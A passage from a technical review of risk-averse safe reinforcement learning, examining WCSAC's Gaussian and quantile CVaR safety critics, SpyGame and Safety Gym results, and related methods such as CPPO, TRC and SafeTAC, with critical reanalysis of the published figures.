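where d̄ is the budget on the discounted scale, so the weight now responds to the predicted CVaR instead of the predicted mean.

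The variance term can therefore change behaviour in two ways. It raises Γ overall, which increases the safety weight, much as a lower budget would. It can also make an action look worse than another with the same mean cost but a narrower range of outcomes. Only the first effect occurs in the two-step example, because both actions have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the gap between them is 1.00 at every α. The second effect is specific to tail weighting and requires a task where some routes are more unpredictable than others.

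A full round of training goes as follows:

1. The agent acts for some steps and stores the state, action, reward, cost and next state of each one.
2. The program draws a random batch from the store and calculates Γ for the sampled states, with actions from the current policy.
3. It updates the reward critics, then the mean and variance networks for cost.
4. It updates the policy, the weight on varied actions and the safety weight.
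5. It moves a second, slowly changing copy of each critic a little towards the current one. These copies supply the next-step predictions in the recursions, which keeps the targets stable.

WCSAC has two reward critics and uses the lower of their predictions, because maximising predicted reward favours actions whose reward a critic has overestimated. The mean-cost network has no such safeguard, although keeping predicted cost low likewise favours actions whose cost the network has underestimated. Adding a multiple of the standard deviation to the predicted mean may partly compensate for these underestimates, which would make the agent safer for a reason unrelated to the tail of the cost distribution.

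Later work has kept most of this design but not the Gaussian. For example, *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) constrains CVaR within a soft actor-critic but predicts the cost distribution as a set of quantiles.

### The experiment on a fixed layout

Yang and colleagues tested WCSAC on two navigation tasks they built in Safety Gym with the Point robot. In the first, the goal and a single hazard stay fixed, and only the robot's starting position varies. The robot loses 0.2 reward on every step, which encourages it to reach the goal quickly. In the second task, the goal and several hazards move to new random positions each episode, and there is no penalty per step.

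The cost budget was 15 per episode, and episodes lasted up to 1,000 steps. Yang and colleagues trained each algorithm for three million steps with three seeds, and they trained WCSAC at three values of α. They then ran the final policies on the fixed-layout task for 100 episodes per seed and pooled the 300 results, so the worst 10% is the 30 episodes with the highest cost across all three runs.

| Method | Mean cost | Worst 90% | Worst 50% | Worst 10% | Return |
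|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, unconstrained | 21.7 | 24.1 | 42.8 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
| CPO | 16.3 | 18.1 | 32.5 | 58.3 | 0.84 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 14.3 | 15.9 | 28.6 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.9 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 8.4 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.9 | 14.3 | −0.43 |
| Random actions | 49.1 | 54.5 | 98.1 | 431.6 | −20.10 |

Every version of WCSAC met its own constraint, but only the one with α = 0.1 kept the average of the worst 10% of costs within the budget of 15. Compared with SAC-Lagrangian, this version reduced that average from 141.8 to 14.3 and the mean cost from 14.3 to 1.4, but return also fell, from 0.27 to −0.43.

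The loss of return is smaller than the change of sign suggests. Returns on this task range from −20.1 for random actions to 0.97 for unconstrained SAC, so a loss of 0.70 is about 3% of the range and equals the penalty for three or four extra steps. But this task is a very easy test of how much return an agent loses by being cautious, because it has only one hazard, which never moves.

In the SAC-Lagrangian row, a tenth of the episodes produced nearly all the cost. The 300 episodes had a total cost of about 4,290, and the worst 30 accounted for about 4,254 of that. The other 270 averaged roughly 0.1 steps in the hazard, so at most about 11% of episodes can have exceeded the budget. In the worst 30, SAC-Lagrangian spent far longer in the hazard than unconstrained SAC typically did, and its worst-10% cost was two and a half times SAC's.

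The most likely explanation is that the robot sometimes got stuck in the hazard. Yang and colleagues saw this early in SAC-Lagrangian's training. The table doesn't report the spread across seeds, so the 30 bad episodes may reflect a risk shared by all three trained policies or come mainly from one bad run.

With WCSAC at α = 0.1, mean cost and worst-10% cost were both about a tenth of what they were with SAC-Lagrangian. Nearly all the cost came from the worst tenth of episodes under both algorithms, so WCSAC reduced the total without making it less concentrated. Tail weighting could explain this, but so could a generally stricter constraint.

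### The odd result at α = 0.9

WCSAC with α = 0.9 had less than a third of SAC-Lagrangian's mean cost and twice its return. This is unexpected because WCSAC at this setting adds less than a fifth of a standard deviation to the predicted mean cost, so the two should behave almost identically.

A tail constraint is stricter than a mean constraint with the same budget, so it permits fewer policies and cannot raise the best achievable return. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 paper, gives this smaller set of policies as the reason that risk-averse methods tend to be conservative. SAC-Lagrangian's mean constraint therefore also permitted the α = 0.9 policy, which had a mean cost of 4.2 and a return of 0.56, and that policy would have solved SAC-Lagrangian's problem better than the one it found.

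So SAC-Lagrangian trained badly on this task, at least in some runs. Getting stuck in the hazard would explain both its higher cost and its lower reward, because each extra step there adds 1 to the cost and subtracts 0.2 from the reward. WCSAC may have avoided this because the variance term helped it learn, or by chance across three seeds.

The WCSAC results do not match their constraints well either. The agent with α = 0.9 had a limit of 15 on the average of its worst 90% of episodes and ended at 4.6. The agent with α = 0.5 ended at 3.6 against the same limit. With costs so far below the limit, the safety weight should have fallen until the agents took more risk for more reward. Only the agent with α = 0.1 finished close to its limit, at 14.3. The differences between the three agents therefore reflect how training happened to go as well as how strict each constraint was.

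In 2022, Yang and colleagues repeated the fixed-layout experiment with ten seeds, a budget of 8 and half as many training steps. This time they ran SAC-Lagrangian as the α = 1 case of the Gaussian version of WCSAC.

| Method | Mean cost | Worst 50% | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian (α = 1) | 8.04 | 13.42 | 0.75 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.5 | 6.16 | 7.30 | 0.66 |

The results are now in the expected order, with the more cautious agent earning slightly less reward. The cost reductions are also much smaller. Going from SAC-Lagrangian to α = 0.5 reduced mean cost by 23% and the average cost of the worst half by 46%, compared with 87% for both in 2021. Unlike in the 2021 table, the costs of the worst half fell by more than the mean.

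The two experiments are only roughly comparable. In 2021, unconstrained SAC incurred nearly all its cost in half of its episodes, whereas in 2022 the cost was spread almost evenly over all of them. The layout or the starting positions had therefore probably changed too. Even so, the ten-seed figures are a better estimate of the effect on this kind of task, and the tenfold reduction from 2021 is probably due in large part to an unusually bad baseline.

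### What the training curves add

The 2021 paper's claims about tail costs all rest on the fixed-layout table and a box plot of the same test episodes. The plot supports the claim that the α = 0.9 agent exceeded the budget about as often as SAC-Lagrangian but was much less likely to have an extreme cost. In drawings of the robot's paths, SAC-Lagrangian and the α = 0.9 agent still take some risk within the budget to earn more reward, while the α = 0.1 agent keeps clear of the hazard.

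The claim that a smaller α leads to fewer violations during training rests on Yang and colleagues' plots of average episode cost and cost rate over time, which cover both tasks and show the standard deviation across runs. Every constrained method except CPO ended within budget on average, and WCSAC incurred less cost at smaller values of α. The α = 0.9 agent stayed close to SAC-Lagrangian, as expected from its small factor. This makes it seem even more likely that a few unusual episodes caused the large gap between them in the final test.

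These curves are the only 2021 results for the task with random layouts, and they include no measure of the tail. This is a serious gap because, when the goal and hazard are fixed, the only variation comes from the robot's starting position and the actions it samples. Yang and colleagues first published CVaR figures for random layouts in 2022, on PointGoal1 and on CarButton1, where a Car robot must press buttons among moving obstacles.

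## Quantile safety critics and the limits of the Gaussian estimate

In 2022, Yang and colleagues gave the worst-case soft actor-critic a second kind of safety critic, which predicts the quantiles of future cost instead of its mean and variance. They were concerned that a Gaussian can have the right mean and standard deviation but still understate the tail, so that training may settle on an unsafe policy.

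### When a Gaussian understates the tail

The Gaussian critic calculates CVaR as the mean plus a fixed number of standard deviations, and that number depends only on α. For other distributions the right number can be much larger. According to *Mean-Covariance Robust Risk Measurement* (2021), the highest CVaR that any distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ can have is

$$\mu+\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}}.$$

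A distribution with two values reaches this limit. A share α of outcomes has the cost given by the formula, and the rest all have one lower cost. *Extremal cases of distortion risk measures with partial information* (2024) derives the same two-point distribution as the worst case for value at risk.

For example, the policy with 90 episodes at cost 0 and 10 at cost 100 has a mean cost of 10 and a standard deviation of 30. The table compares its true CVaR with the Gaussian estimate.

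| α | Gaussian factor on σ | Largest possible factor | Gaussian CVaR | True CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.195 | 0.33 | 16 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 34 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 1.755 | 3.00 | 63 | 100 |
| 0.02 | 2.42 | 7.00 | 83 | 100 |

The Gaussian estimate is much too low at α = 0.1 but much too high at α = 0.5. When α is larger than the share of bad episodes, the true tail average includes many episodes with no cost, which the Gaussian formula cannot account for.

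The error is limited further because costs are never negative. The worst half of episodes can average at most twice the overall mean, and the worst tenth at most ten times. Together with the formula above, these limits imply that the true CVaR can be up to about 60% higher than the Gaussian estimate at α = 0.1, but at most 11% higher at α = 0.5. These figures assume the critic has learned the mean and variance correctly. The shape of the distribution is therefore a serious problem for a Gaussian critic at α = 0.1 and a minor one at α = 0.5, the tail setting that Yang and colleagues used in their 2022 tests on PointGoal1 and CarButton1.

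### How the quantile critic works

The quantile at level τ is the cost that a share τ of outcomes does not exceed. A critic can learn it by penalising errors unequally, a method that *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (2017) brought to this kind of training. If u is the target minus the prediction, the loss is

$$\rho_\tau(u)=\begin{cases}\tau\,u & u\ge 0\\ (1-\tau)\,|u| & u<0.\end{cases}$$

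At τ = 0.9, a prediction that is too low incurs nine times the penalty of one that is too high by the same amount. The prediction therefore settles at a value higher than about nine in ten outcomes.

Yang and colleagues use an implicit quantile network, which takes τ as an input along with the state and action, so that one network can return any quantile. For each stored step, the training program does the following:

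1. It draws several levels τ at random between 0 and 1, and separately draws several levels τ′.
2. For each τ′ it calculates a target, which is the cost of the current step plus the discounted τ′-quantile predicted for the next state and action.
3. It moves the predicted quantile at each τ towards all of these targets, using the unequal loss.

To estimate CVaR, the program draws K levels from the top share α and averages the predicted costs:

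$$\Gamma_\alpha(s,a)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K} C_{\tau_k}(s,a),\qquad \tau_k\sim U[1-\alpha,\,1].$$

This number replaces the Gaussian estimate in the policy and safety-weight updates, and the rest of the algorithm stays the same. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) notes that such critics are now common in safe reinforcement learning.

In theory, a large enough network can fit any cost distribution this way. But the Gaussian critic has an advantage, as Rowland, Dadashi and colleagues (2019) explain in *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*. A critic can learn the mean and variance exactly from one-step updates, because their values at the next state contain all the information needed to calculate them at the current one. A finite set of quantiles lacks this property, so some error remains even in problems small enough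 for the program to store a separate value for every state, though it shrinks as the number of quantiles grows.

Errors in the quantiles also matter more for smaller tails. Keswani and colleagues show that if the learned quantiles have a root-mean-square error of δ, the CVaR estimate can be wrong by up to δ/√α. This bound is 1.4δ at α = 0.5 and 3.2δ at α = 0.1.

### The bias from the Huber loss

Yang and colleagues use a smoothed version of the quantile loss, called the quantile Huber loss. The slope of the plain loss stays the same however small the error, so updates do not shrink as a prediction approaches its target. The Huber version squares errors smaller than a threshold κ and treats larger ones much as the plain loss does. This makes training easier, but the value that minimises the loss is no longer the true quantile.

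The bias can be large when costs are small compared with κ. Suppose κ is 1 and an action leads to a cost of 1 with probability 0.1 and no cost otherwise. The true CVaR at α = 0.1 is 1. Values that minimise the Huber loss give 0.70, only slightly better than the Gaussian estimate of 0.63. If the possible cost is 10 instead of 1, the true CVaR is 10 and the Huber estimate is 9.5, so the relative bias falls from 30% to 5%.

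Yang and colleagues set κ to 1 in their Safety Gym tests. After discounting, a budget of 25 is about 2.5 and a budget of 8 is about 0.8, so many prediction errors near the limit would have been smaller than κ, where the Huber loss is squared. They acknowledge that this loss may bias the predicted distribution, especially for larger κ, and leave the size of the bias to future work.

Rowland and colleagues found that this bias can build up over repeated updates, because the standard method treats the learned values as samples of the outcome. In a chain of 15 states with κ = 1, they greatly reduced the error by first converting the learned values into a distribution consistent with them, a step they call imputation. Yang and colleagues mention this remedy but did not use it. Researchers often choose κ by rules of thumb or trial and error, according to *A Robust Quantile Huber Loss With Interpretable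 Parameter Adjustment* (Malekzadeh, Plataniotis and colleagues, 2024).

### SpyGame

Yang and colleagues built a toy problem called SpyGame to test the two critics on known cost distributions. A spy goes on a series of missions, gathering information (the reward) and leaving traces (the cost). On each mission the agent chooses a level of risk a between 0 and 1. The reward is uniform between −0.25 + a and 0.75 + a + 0.5a², and the cost is uniform between 0.5a and 1.5a.

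In the single-peaked version, every spy completes 100 missions and the budget is 25. The total cost is a sum of many random amounts, so its distribution is close to Gaussian. In the two-peaked version, the budget is 15 and a spy retires after five missions unless the average reward so far is above 0.15. Spies who retire early have very low total costs, which creates the second peak.

The squared term in the reward gives an agent under an expected-cost constraint a reason to gamble. In the single-peaked version, a spy who always chooses a = 0.25 has a mean cost of 25 and an expected return of 51.6. A spy who chooses a = 1 on a random quarter of missions and a = 0 on the rest has the same mean cost and an expected return of 56.3, but the standard deviation of total cost rises from 0.7 to 4.6, and the CVaR at α = 0.1 from about 26 to 33. A tail constraint therefore penalises the second policy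 more, although a mean constraint treats them the same. Few Safety Gym tasks offer such a clear choice between a steady policy and an erratic one.

Yang and colleagues trained small networks for 30,000 steps and ran each final policy for 10,000 episodes. They repeated the experiment five times at a range of values of α.

- With α = 1, both critics roughly met the expected-cost constraint in both versions of the game, and their average costs were very close.
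- In the single-peaked version, both critics met the tail constraint at every α. As α fell, costs ended further below the budget and varied more between runs, particularly with the Gaussian critic.
- In the two-peaked version, the quantile critic met the constraint at every α. The Gaussian critic met it only for α between 0.7 and 1, and exceeded the budget by more as α fell.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the Gaussian approximation cannot control risk when costs have two peaks. Their Gaussian agent did break the constraint in SpyGame, but the Gaussian is unlikely to have understated the tail, because the extra peak is at the low-cost end. By the published reward formula, 22.5% of spies would retire early if they always chose a = 0, and riskier choices make retirement less likely. Suppose 10% retire at a cost of 1 and the others all finish at 15. The true CVaR at α = 0.1 is 15, but a Gaussian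 with the correct mean and standard deviation gives 21, which should have made the agent too cautious. The agent may have learned the mean or variance badly, or its safety weight may have responded to an unrepresentative mix of stored states. SpyGame is therefore good evidence that the quantile critic worked better in this setting, but poor evidence that the two peaks were the reason.

### Three Safety Gym tasks

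Yang and colleagues then compared the critics on three navigation tasks. StaticEnv, their fixed-layout task, has a budget of 8. PointGoal and CarButton are Safety Gym's PointGoal1 and CarButton1, each with a budget of 25 and 4.5 million training steps.

For each method, the table gives the mean cost, the average cost of the worst half of episodes, and the return over 1,000 test episodes pooled from ten seeds. The Gaussian critic at α = 1 is SAC-Lagrangian.

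| Method | StaticEnv (budget 8) | PointGoal (budget 25) | CarButton (budget 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, unconstrained | 18.5 / 19.1 / 0.87 | 62.8 / 71.6 / 28.9 | 201.1 / 247.1 / 21.4 |
| CPO | 9.3 / 14.7 / −0.63 | 43.0 / 50.4 / 21.5 | 80.2 / 116.3 / 3.6 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 6.3 / 8.9 / −0.76 | 24.5 / 30.1 / 17.8 | 26.2 / 35.1 / 0.5 |
| Gaussian, α = 1 | 8.0 / 13.4 / 0.75 | 40.4 / 61.2 / 23.1 | 65.0 / 80.9 / 11.5 |
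| Quantile, α = 1 | 7.8 / 9.6 / 0.46 | 23.4 / 28.7 / 15.5 | 24.0 / 32.3 / 1.4 |
| Gaussian, α = 0.5 | 6.2 / 7.3 / 0.66 | 37.2 / 38.3 / 19.5 | 58.5 / 63.0 / 7.1 |
| Quantile, α = 0.5 | 5.1 / 7.2 / 0.40 | 20.8 / 22.6 / 9.2 | 16.0 / 20.1 / 0.6 |

Only the two agents with quantile critics met their own constraints on all three tasks. The one with α = 0.5 was also the only agent whose average cost over the worst half of episodes was within budget on PointGoal and CarButton. This is a mild version of "worst case", since up to half of all episodes could exceed the budget while that average stays within it.

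The quantile critic's success looks less remarkable beside the results of PPO-Lagrangian, which uses a plain expected-cost constraint and no distributional critic, yet had a mean cost of 24.5 on PointGoal and 26.2 on CarButton. On PointGoal it also had a higher return than the quantile agent with α = 1, at almost the same cost. Compared with the Gaussian agent at α = 0.5, its return was 9% lower, its mean cost 34% lower, and its worst-half cost 21% lower.

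PPO-Lagrangian had a return of −0.76 on StaticEnv, where every version of the worst-case algorithm had a positive return. Yang and colleagues note that it learns more slowly than algorithms that reuse stored experience. But its results on the two harder tasks show that an expected-cost constraint is enough to bring mean cost close to the budget. SAC-Lagrangian had mean costs of 40 and 65 because it failed to enforce its constraint.

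### Separating the critic from the risk level

The last four rows of the table combine two types of critic with two values of α, so readers can compare the critics at the same α and the α values with the same critic.

On CarButton, replacing the Gaussian critic with the quantile critic at α = 1 reduced mean cost from 65.0 to 24.0. Both agents had the same constraint on average cost, so tail weighting did not contribute to this reduction. Lowering α to 0.5 with the quantile critic then reduced it to 16.0. About five sixths of the total reduction therefore came from the change of critic.

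Return fell from 11.5 to 1.4 with the new critic and to 0.6 with the lower α. Unconstrained SAC had a return of 21.4, so the two quantile agents achieved only 7% and 3% of that. They pressed hardly any buttons, so they had much less need to drive near hazards.

PointGoal is a better test because every agent there earned a substantial return. Changing the critic at α = 1 reduced mean cost by 42% and return by 33%. Lowering α with the quantile critic reduced mean cost by a further 11% and worst-half cost by 21%, but it also reduced return by 40%. Part of this extra loss of return may come from imperfect training rather than the tail constraint.

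On StaticEnv at α = 1, mean cost was almost the same with the Gaussian critic (8.0) as with the quantile critic (7.8). The quantile critic had a large advantage only on the two tasks with random layouts.

If tail weighting does more than tighten the constraint, it should reduce cost in the highest-cost episodes by more than it reduces mean cost. This effect is clearest for the Gaussian critic on PointGoal, where lowering α from 1 to 0.5 reduced worst-half cost from 61.2 to 38.3 but left mean cost nearly unchanged, going from 40.4 to 37.2. The gap between the two measures also narrowed in four of the other five comparisons. The exception was the quantile critic on StaticEnv.

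The PointGoal figures, however, are hard to reconcile with the same agent's cost histogram. A mean of 37.2 and a worst-half average of 38.3 imply that the better half averaged about 36. Nearly every episode would then have had almost the same cost, despite the random layouts, and at most 8% could have been within the budget of 25. But Yang and colleagues describe the histogram, drawn from the same test episodes, as showing only "some unsafe trajectories". The worst-half figure may be wrong, or it may come from averages over several episodes instead of single ones.

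The table also doesn't report variation between seeds. Because the episodes are pooled, a narrower gap could mean either that each policy had a smaller tail or that the ten policies were more alike. The PointGoal result therefore suggests that a tail constraint changed the shape of the cost distribution, but the evidence that the new critic reduced average cost is much stronger.

### Why the Gaussian agents stayed unsafe

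The safety weight should keep rising while an agent's costs are above the limit. On PointGoal and CarButton, however, the weights of both Gaussian agents quickly settled at a small value, even though the agents' real costs stayed well above the limit.

Yang and colleagues infer that the critic's predictions were too low. Once the predicted cost was below the limit, the algorithm reduced the weight, which left the policy little incentive to become safer. With the quantile critic, the weights swung sharply early in training, but the final policies met their constraints.

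In their conclusion, Yang and colleagues give a slightly different reason, that the weight did not update fast enough to reflect the current policy. This fits the plots less well, because a weight that was only slow to update would still have been rising at the end of training, and the plotted weights had levelled off.

The inference about low predictions is plausible, but the Gaussian shape explains little of the failure. At α = 1, the algorithm multiplies the standard deviation by zero, so the constraint uses only the predicted mean, yet the agent's mean cost on CarButton was still 2.6 times the budget. At α = 0.5, a Gaussian with the right mean and variance can underestimate worst-half cost by only about a tenth, but that cost on CarButton was 2.5 times the budget. The comparison is rough because training applies a discounted limit to an average over stored states. The critic probably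 learned the wrong mean, which a better model of the tail would not by itself correct.

*The Statistical Benefits of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning for Value Estimation* (Rowland, Tang and colleagues, 2023) offers one possible explanation for why a quantile critic might learn a better mean. The paper compares ordinary learning of the mean with averaging 128 learned quantiles in nine small environments, with 1,000 updates per run and 1,000 repetitions. The quantile method often estimated the mean more accurately in environments with randomness, but ordinary learning was far better in a fully deterministic one.

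A likely reason is that a single surprising outcome can change an ordinary prediction a lot, whereas quantile updates have a fixed maximum size. Hazard costs on random layouts are noisy in this way, and on the fixed layout the two critics had similar mean costs. Both observations fit this explanation, but these experiments stored a separate value for each state instead of training neural networks, and they measured prediction accuracy without training a policy.

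Yang and colleagues suggest instead that quantile regression improves exploration and avoids overfitting. They present this as a hypothesis in the journal paper but as an established benefit in a short workshop version, *Refined Risk Management in Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Distributional Safety Critic* (2022). They did not test it in either paper.

The network's design is another possible cause. The quantile critic has an extra component to process τ, and *Risk Aversion and Guided Exploration in Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, 2023) reports that each training update for this critic takes about twice as long. Training the larger network to predict only the mean would help separate the effect of its design from the effect of predicting quantiles.

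A Gaussian critic does not always fail in this way. Tetteh and Fleming used one at α = 0.1 with the safety weight fixed at 5, and every seed was tail-safe on HalfCheetah and Ant. The fixed weight may have helped, because it cannot fall when the critic's predictions are too low, but these velocity tasks are also easier than navigation among random hazards.

### Safety during training

All the costs in the table were measured after training. Whichever critic it uses, an agent that starts with no knowledge of its environment has to enter hazards before the critic can learn to predict their cost. Yang and colleagues list this as a limitation, writing that they "cannot ensure a safe training process".

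Yang's thesis addresses safety during training with a separate method. An agent first learns to explore safely in a controlled setting where violations do no harm, using a cost signal but no task reward. Its policy then guides a second agent that learns the real task. This moves the early violations into the controlled setting, but the dangers there must match those of the real one.

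## Tail constraints on whole episodes in PPO and trust-region methods

PPO and the trust-region methods collect new experience with the current policy before each update. If a batch contains enough complete episodes, the training program can rank them by cost and learn directly from the worst ones, without a critic that predicts the tail. Several groups have built CVaR constraints for these algorithms, but "the tail" can mean the highest-cost episodes, the lowest-return episodes, or the highest-cost single steps. WCSAC's supporters claim to reduce only the first of these.

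### Learning from the worst episodes

The usual starting point is the definition of CVaR that Chow and colleagues used, known as the Rockafellar–Uryasev form, which minimises ν + (1/α)E[(C − ν)⁺] over the threshold ν. The slope of this expression with respect to ν is 1 − P(C > ν)/α. It is zero when exactly a share α of episodes cost more than ν, which is where the minimum lies. A small shift in ν therefore has almost no effect, so although the threshold moves with the policy, the program can hold it fixed while it differentiates with respect to the policy's parameters θ:

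$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C-\nu)^+\;\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(\xi)\big].$$

Here ξ is one complete episode, and ∇ log P is the direction in parameter space that makes that episode more likely. This direction is a sum with one term for each action the agent took. Moving against the gradient makes episodes that cost more than ν less likely, in proportion to how far their cost exceeds ν.

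Suppose a batch of 20,000 steps contains 20 navigation episodes. Sixteen have no cost, two cost 30, one costs 60 and one costs 100. At α = 0.1, the tail is the worst two episodes, ν is 30, and the CVaR is 80. The excesses are 30 and 70, so one episode supplies 70% of the weight in the gradient. The two episodes that cost 30 have no weight, even though they exceed the usual budget of 25. A gradient for the mean cost would use all four episodes with a cost.

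Only αN of the N episodes in a batch are useful, so the estimate becomes very noisy for small α. The formula also penalizes every action in an episode equally. If a robot drives safely for 900 steps and then gets stuck in a hazard, the gradient discourages the 900 safe actions as much as the one that led into the hazard. Averaging over many episodes corrects this, because safe actions also occur in low-cost episodes, but the tail contains few episodes to average over. PPO normally reduces the problem with a critic, which estimates for each step whether the action turned out better or worse than expected.

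### CPPO and the tail of the return

Ying, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk*, combined this gradient with PPO and called the result CPPO. Their constraint applies to the return, not to a safety cost. The agent maximises its average return while keeping the average over the worst share α of episodes above a threshold b:

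$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}[R]\quad\text{subject to}\quad -\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(-R)\ge b.$$

Here, R is the discounted return. Other papers use the name CPPO for PPO with a CVaR constraint on cost, and Tangri and Calliess tested a version of this kind, so results for "CPPO" do not all concern the same algorithm.

Ying and colleagues wanted policies that keep working when the environment changes. They proved that if a change alters the transition probabilities by at most ε in total variation, the expected return can change by at most

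$$\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon\,\big(\max_s V(s)-\min_s V(s)\big),$$

where V(s) is the expected future return from state s. They derived a similar bound for errors in what the agent observes. Both bounds shrink as the gap between the best and worst states narrows, so raising the return from bad states ought to make a policy more robust. The worst state's value is hard to estimate, and focusing on it could make the agent too cautious, so they constrain the worst share of returns instead. The bound gives only loose support for this. With γ = 0.99 the factor in front is 198, so even a 1% change in the transition probabilities permits a loss of almost twice the gap.

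The threshold b also differs from a safety budget because it changes during training. After each round, the program sets b to the average return of the worst K episodes out of N, with K/N larger than α. For example, if the worst 10% of episodes averaged 500 and the worst 20% averaged 700, the next round might require the worst 10% to average 700. The constraint keeps pushing up returns in the worst episodes, but the final policy doesn't have to meet a fixed standard.

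The experiments used five standard MuJoCo locomotion tasks, with ten seeds per method. VPG is a basic policy gradient method, and PG-CMDP is an earlier CVaR policy gradient method that Ying and colleagues reimplemented with a neural network. The table gives the mean return and the standard deviation across the ten policies.

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Swimmer | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
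| VPG | 12.8 ± 0.0 | 896.9 ± 531.1 | 628.6 ± 229.4 | 48.3 ± 11.3 | 888.4 ± 209.5 |
| TRPO | 1,625.4 ± 356.4 | 2,073.8 ± 741.3 | 2,005.6 ± 398.7 | 101.2 ± 29.3 | 2,391.4 ± 455.3 |
| PPO | 3,372.2 ± 301.4 | 3,245.4 ± 947.3 | 2,946.3 ± 944.3 | 122.0 ± 7.9 | 2,726.0 ± 886.0 |
| PG-CMDP | 7.4 ± 3.6 | 928.7 ± 562.9 | 596.7 ± 219.9 | 55.4 ± 18.8 | 1,039.2 ± 21.1 |
| CPPO | 3,514.7 ± 247.2 | 3,680.5 ± 1,121.3 | 3,194.0 ± 648.2 | 182.5 ± 46.0 | 3,144.6 ± 158.4 |

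CPPO had the highest mean return on every task. Its lead over PPO was 50% on Swimmer and 4–15% on the other tasks, where it was small relative to the variation between seeds. PG-CMDP, which also uses a CVaR gradient, did about as well as VPG. Ying and colleagues attribute CPPO's advantage over PG-CMDP to better policy optimisation, so most of that gap comes from PPO.

Wherever CPPO really did beat PPO, the extra gradient from the constraint must have helped training find a better policy, because a constraint cannot raise the best achievable average return. The CPPO paper suggests that penalising low-return episodes also improves the average. WCSAC with α = 0.9 had a similarly surprising lead over SAC-Lagrangian in 2021.

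After training, Ying and colleagues tested robustness by changing the robots' body mass in some runs and adding Gaussian noise to their observations in others. Every method did worse as the disturbance grew. CPPO kept a higher return than the baselines, most clearly on Swimmer and Hopper. It also had its largest percentage leads over PPO on those two tasks without any disturbance, so part of its advantage was already present before the disturbances were added. VPG and PG-CMDP were hardly affected, but their returns were already low.

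This is reasonable evidence that CPPO is more robust on some tasks, but it doesn't show whether a tail constraint reduces violations, because the tasks have no safety cost or budget. Low returns are also a poor substitute for violations. A fall ends the episode on Hopper and Walker2d, so a low return may reflect an accident, but in Swimmer, where CPPO gained most, the robot can't fall.

### Trust-region methods with a CVaR constraint on cost

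*TRC* (Kim and Oh, 2023) replaces the expected-cost constraint in CPO with a constraint on the CVaR of cost. Kim and Oh chose a trust-region method to keep the safety weight from oscillating.

CPO needs to know, before it updates the policy, how much a slightly different policy would cost. For the mean, it can estimate this from the current policy's data by reweighting actions according to how likely the new policy is to take them. It is harder for CVaR, since the worst episodes may change along with the policy. Kim and Oh avoid ranking episodes by assuming, as WCSAC does, that discounted cost is Gaussian. CVaR then depends only on the mean cost m and the mean squared cost s, and the constraint on a new policy π′ becomes

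$$m(\pi')+\frac{\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha}\sqrt{s(\pi')-m(\pi')^2}\;\le\;\bar d .$$

Each update works as follows:

1. The agent collects a batch with the current policy, and the program trains critics for reward, cost and squared cost.
2. The program estimates how m and s would change for nearby policies.
3. It looks for the policy with the highest estimated reward that satisfies the constraint and stays within a set distance of the current one.
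4. If it finds no such policy, it ignores reward and takes a step that reduces CVaR.

All the episodes in the batch contribute to m and s, so the update does not depend on just two or three extreme episodes. But errors in the Gaussian formula also affect the update, and they can be large at α = 0.1.

Kim and Oh also derived an upper bound on the new policy's CVaR. In practice they drop a term that grows with the distance between the old and new policies, because it would force very small steps. Without that term, the bound becomes an approximation that can underestimate the CVaR. CPO, which usually exceeded the cost budget in Ray and colleagues' tests, makes the same kind of simplification.

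TRC's constraint, unlike WCSAC's, measures discounted cost only from the start of the episode, so with a discount factor of 0.99, the first 300 steps receive 95% of the weight.

Kim and Oh tested TRC on simulated navigation tasks with several robots, and trained a policy in simulation for a real Jackal, a small wheeled robot. They report that TRC satisfied its constraints in every experiment and improved performance by a factor of 1.93 over the baselines. That factor is difficult to interpret. Kim, Heo and Oh, in *SafeTAC*, give the score used in the TRC experiments as

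$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{total reward}}{1+\text{number of violations}},$$

where a violation is an entry into a hazardous region. An agent that earns 20 with one violation scores 10, and so does an agent that earns 10 with none. Going from one violation to none doubles the score without any change in reward, while going from 50 to 49 raises it by only 2%. If the factor of 1.93 refers to this score, as seems likely, it could reflect more reward, fewer violations or both. It can't show how many violations TRC avoided at a given return.

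In *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (2023), Kim and Oh describe TRC's policies as having almost no violations and high returns, and extend the method to learn from stored experience. SafeTAC also uses stored experience, a trust region and WCSAC's Gaussian estimate of CVaR. The SafeTAC paper compares it with CPO, TRC and WCSAC on the Safety Gym Goal task, using the Point, Car and Doggo robots, and also reports almost no violations.

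Their cost signal was easier to learn from than the standard one, which is 0 outside a hazard and 1 inside. Theirs rises smoothly as the robot approaches. By their formula, it is about 0.27 ten centimetres outside the edge, 0.5 at the edge and 0.88 at the centre. The low violation counts may be partly due to the agent receiving this signal before it enters the hazard, as well as to the CVaR constraint.

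Kim and colleagues also explain why safety critics need more accurate predictions than reward critics. If a reward critic is off by the same amount for every action, the best action stays the same, but a constraint compares the critic's prediction with a fixed limit, so the same kind of error could make the agent too cautious or too reckless. WCSAC trains its critics on one-step targets, which rely heavily on the critic's own predictions for the next state. SafeTAC's targets combine real costs from several steps, which should reduce the bias from those predictions. This bias may help explain why the Gaussian WCSAC agents stayed unsafe on PointGoal1 and CarButton1.

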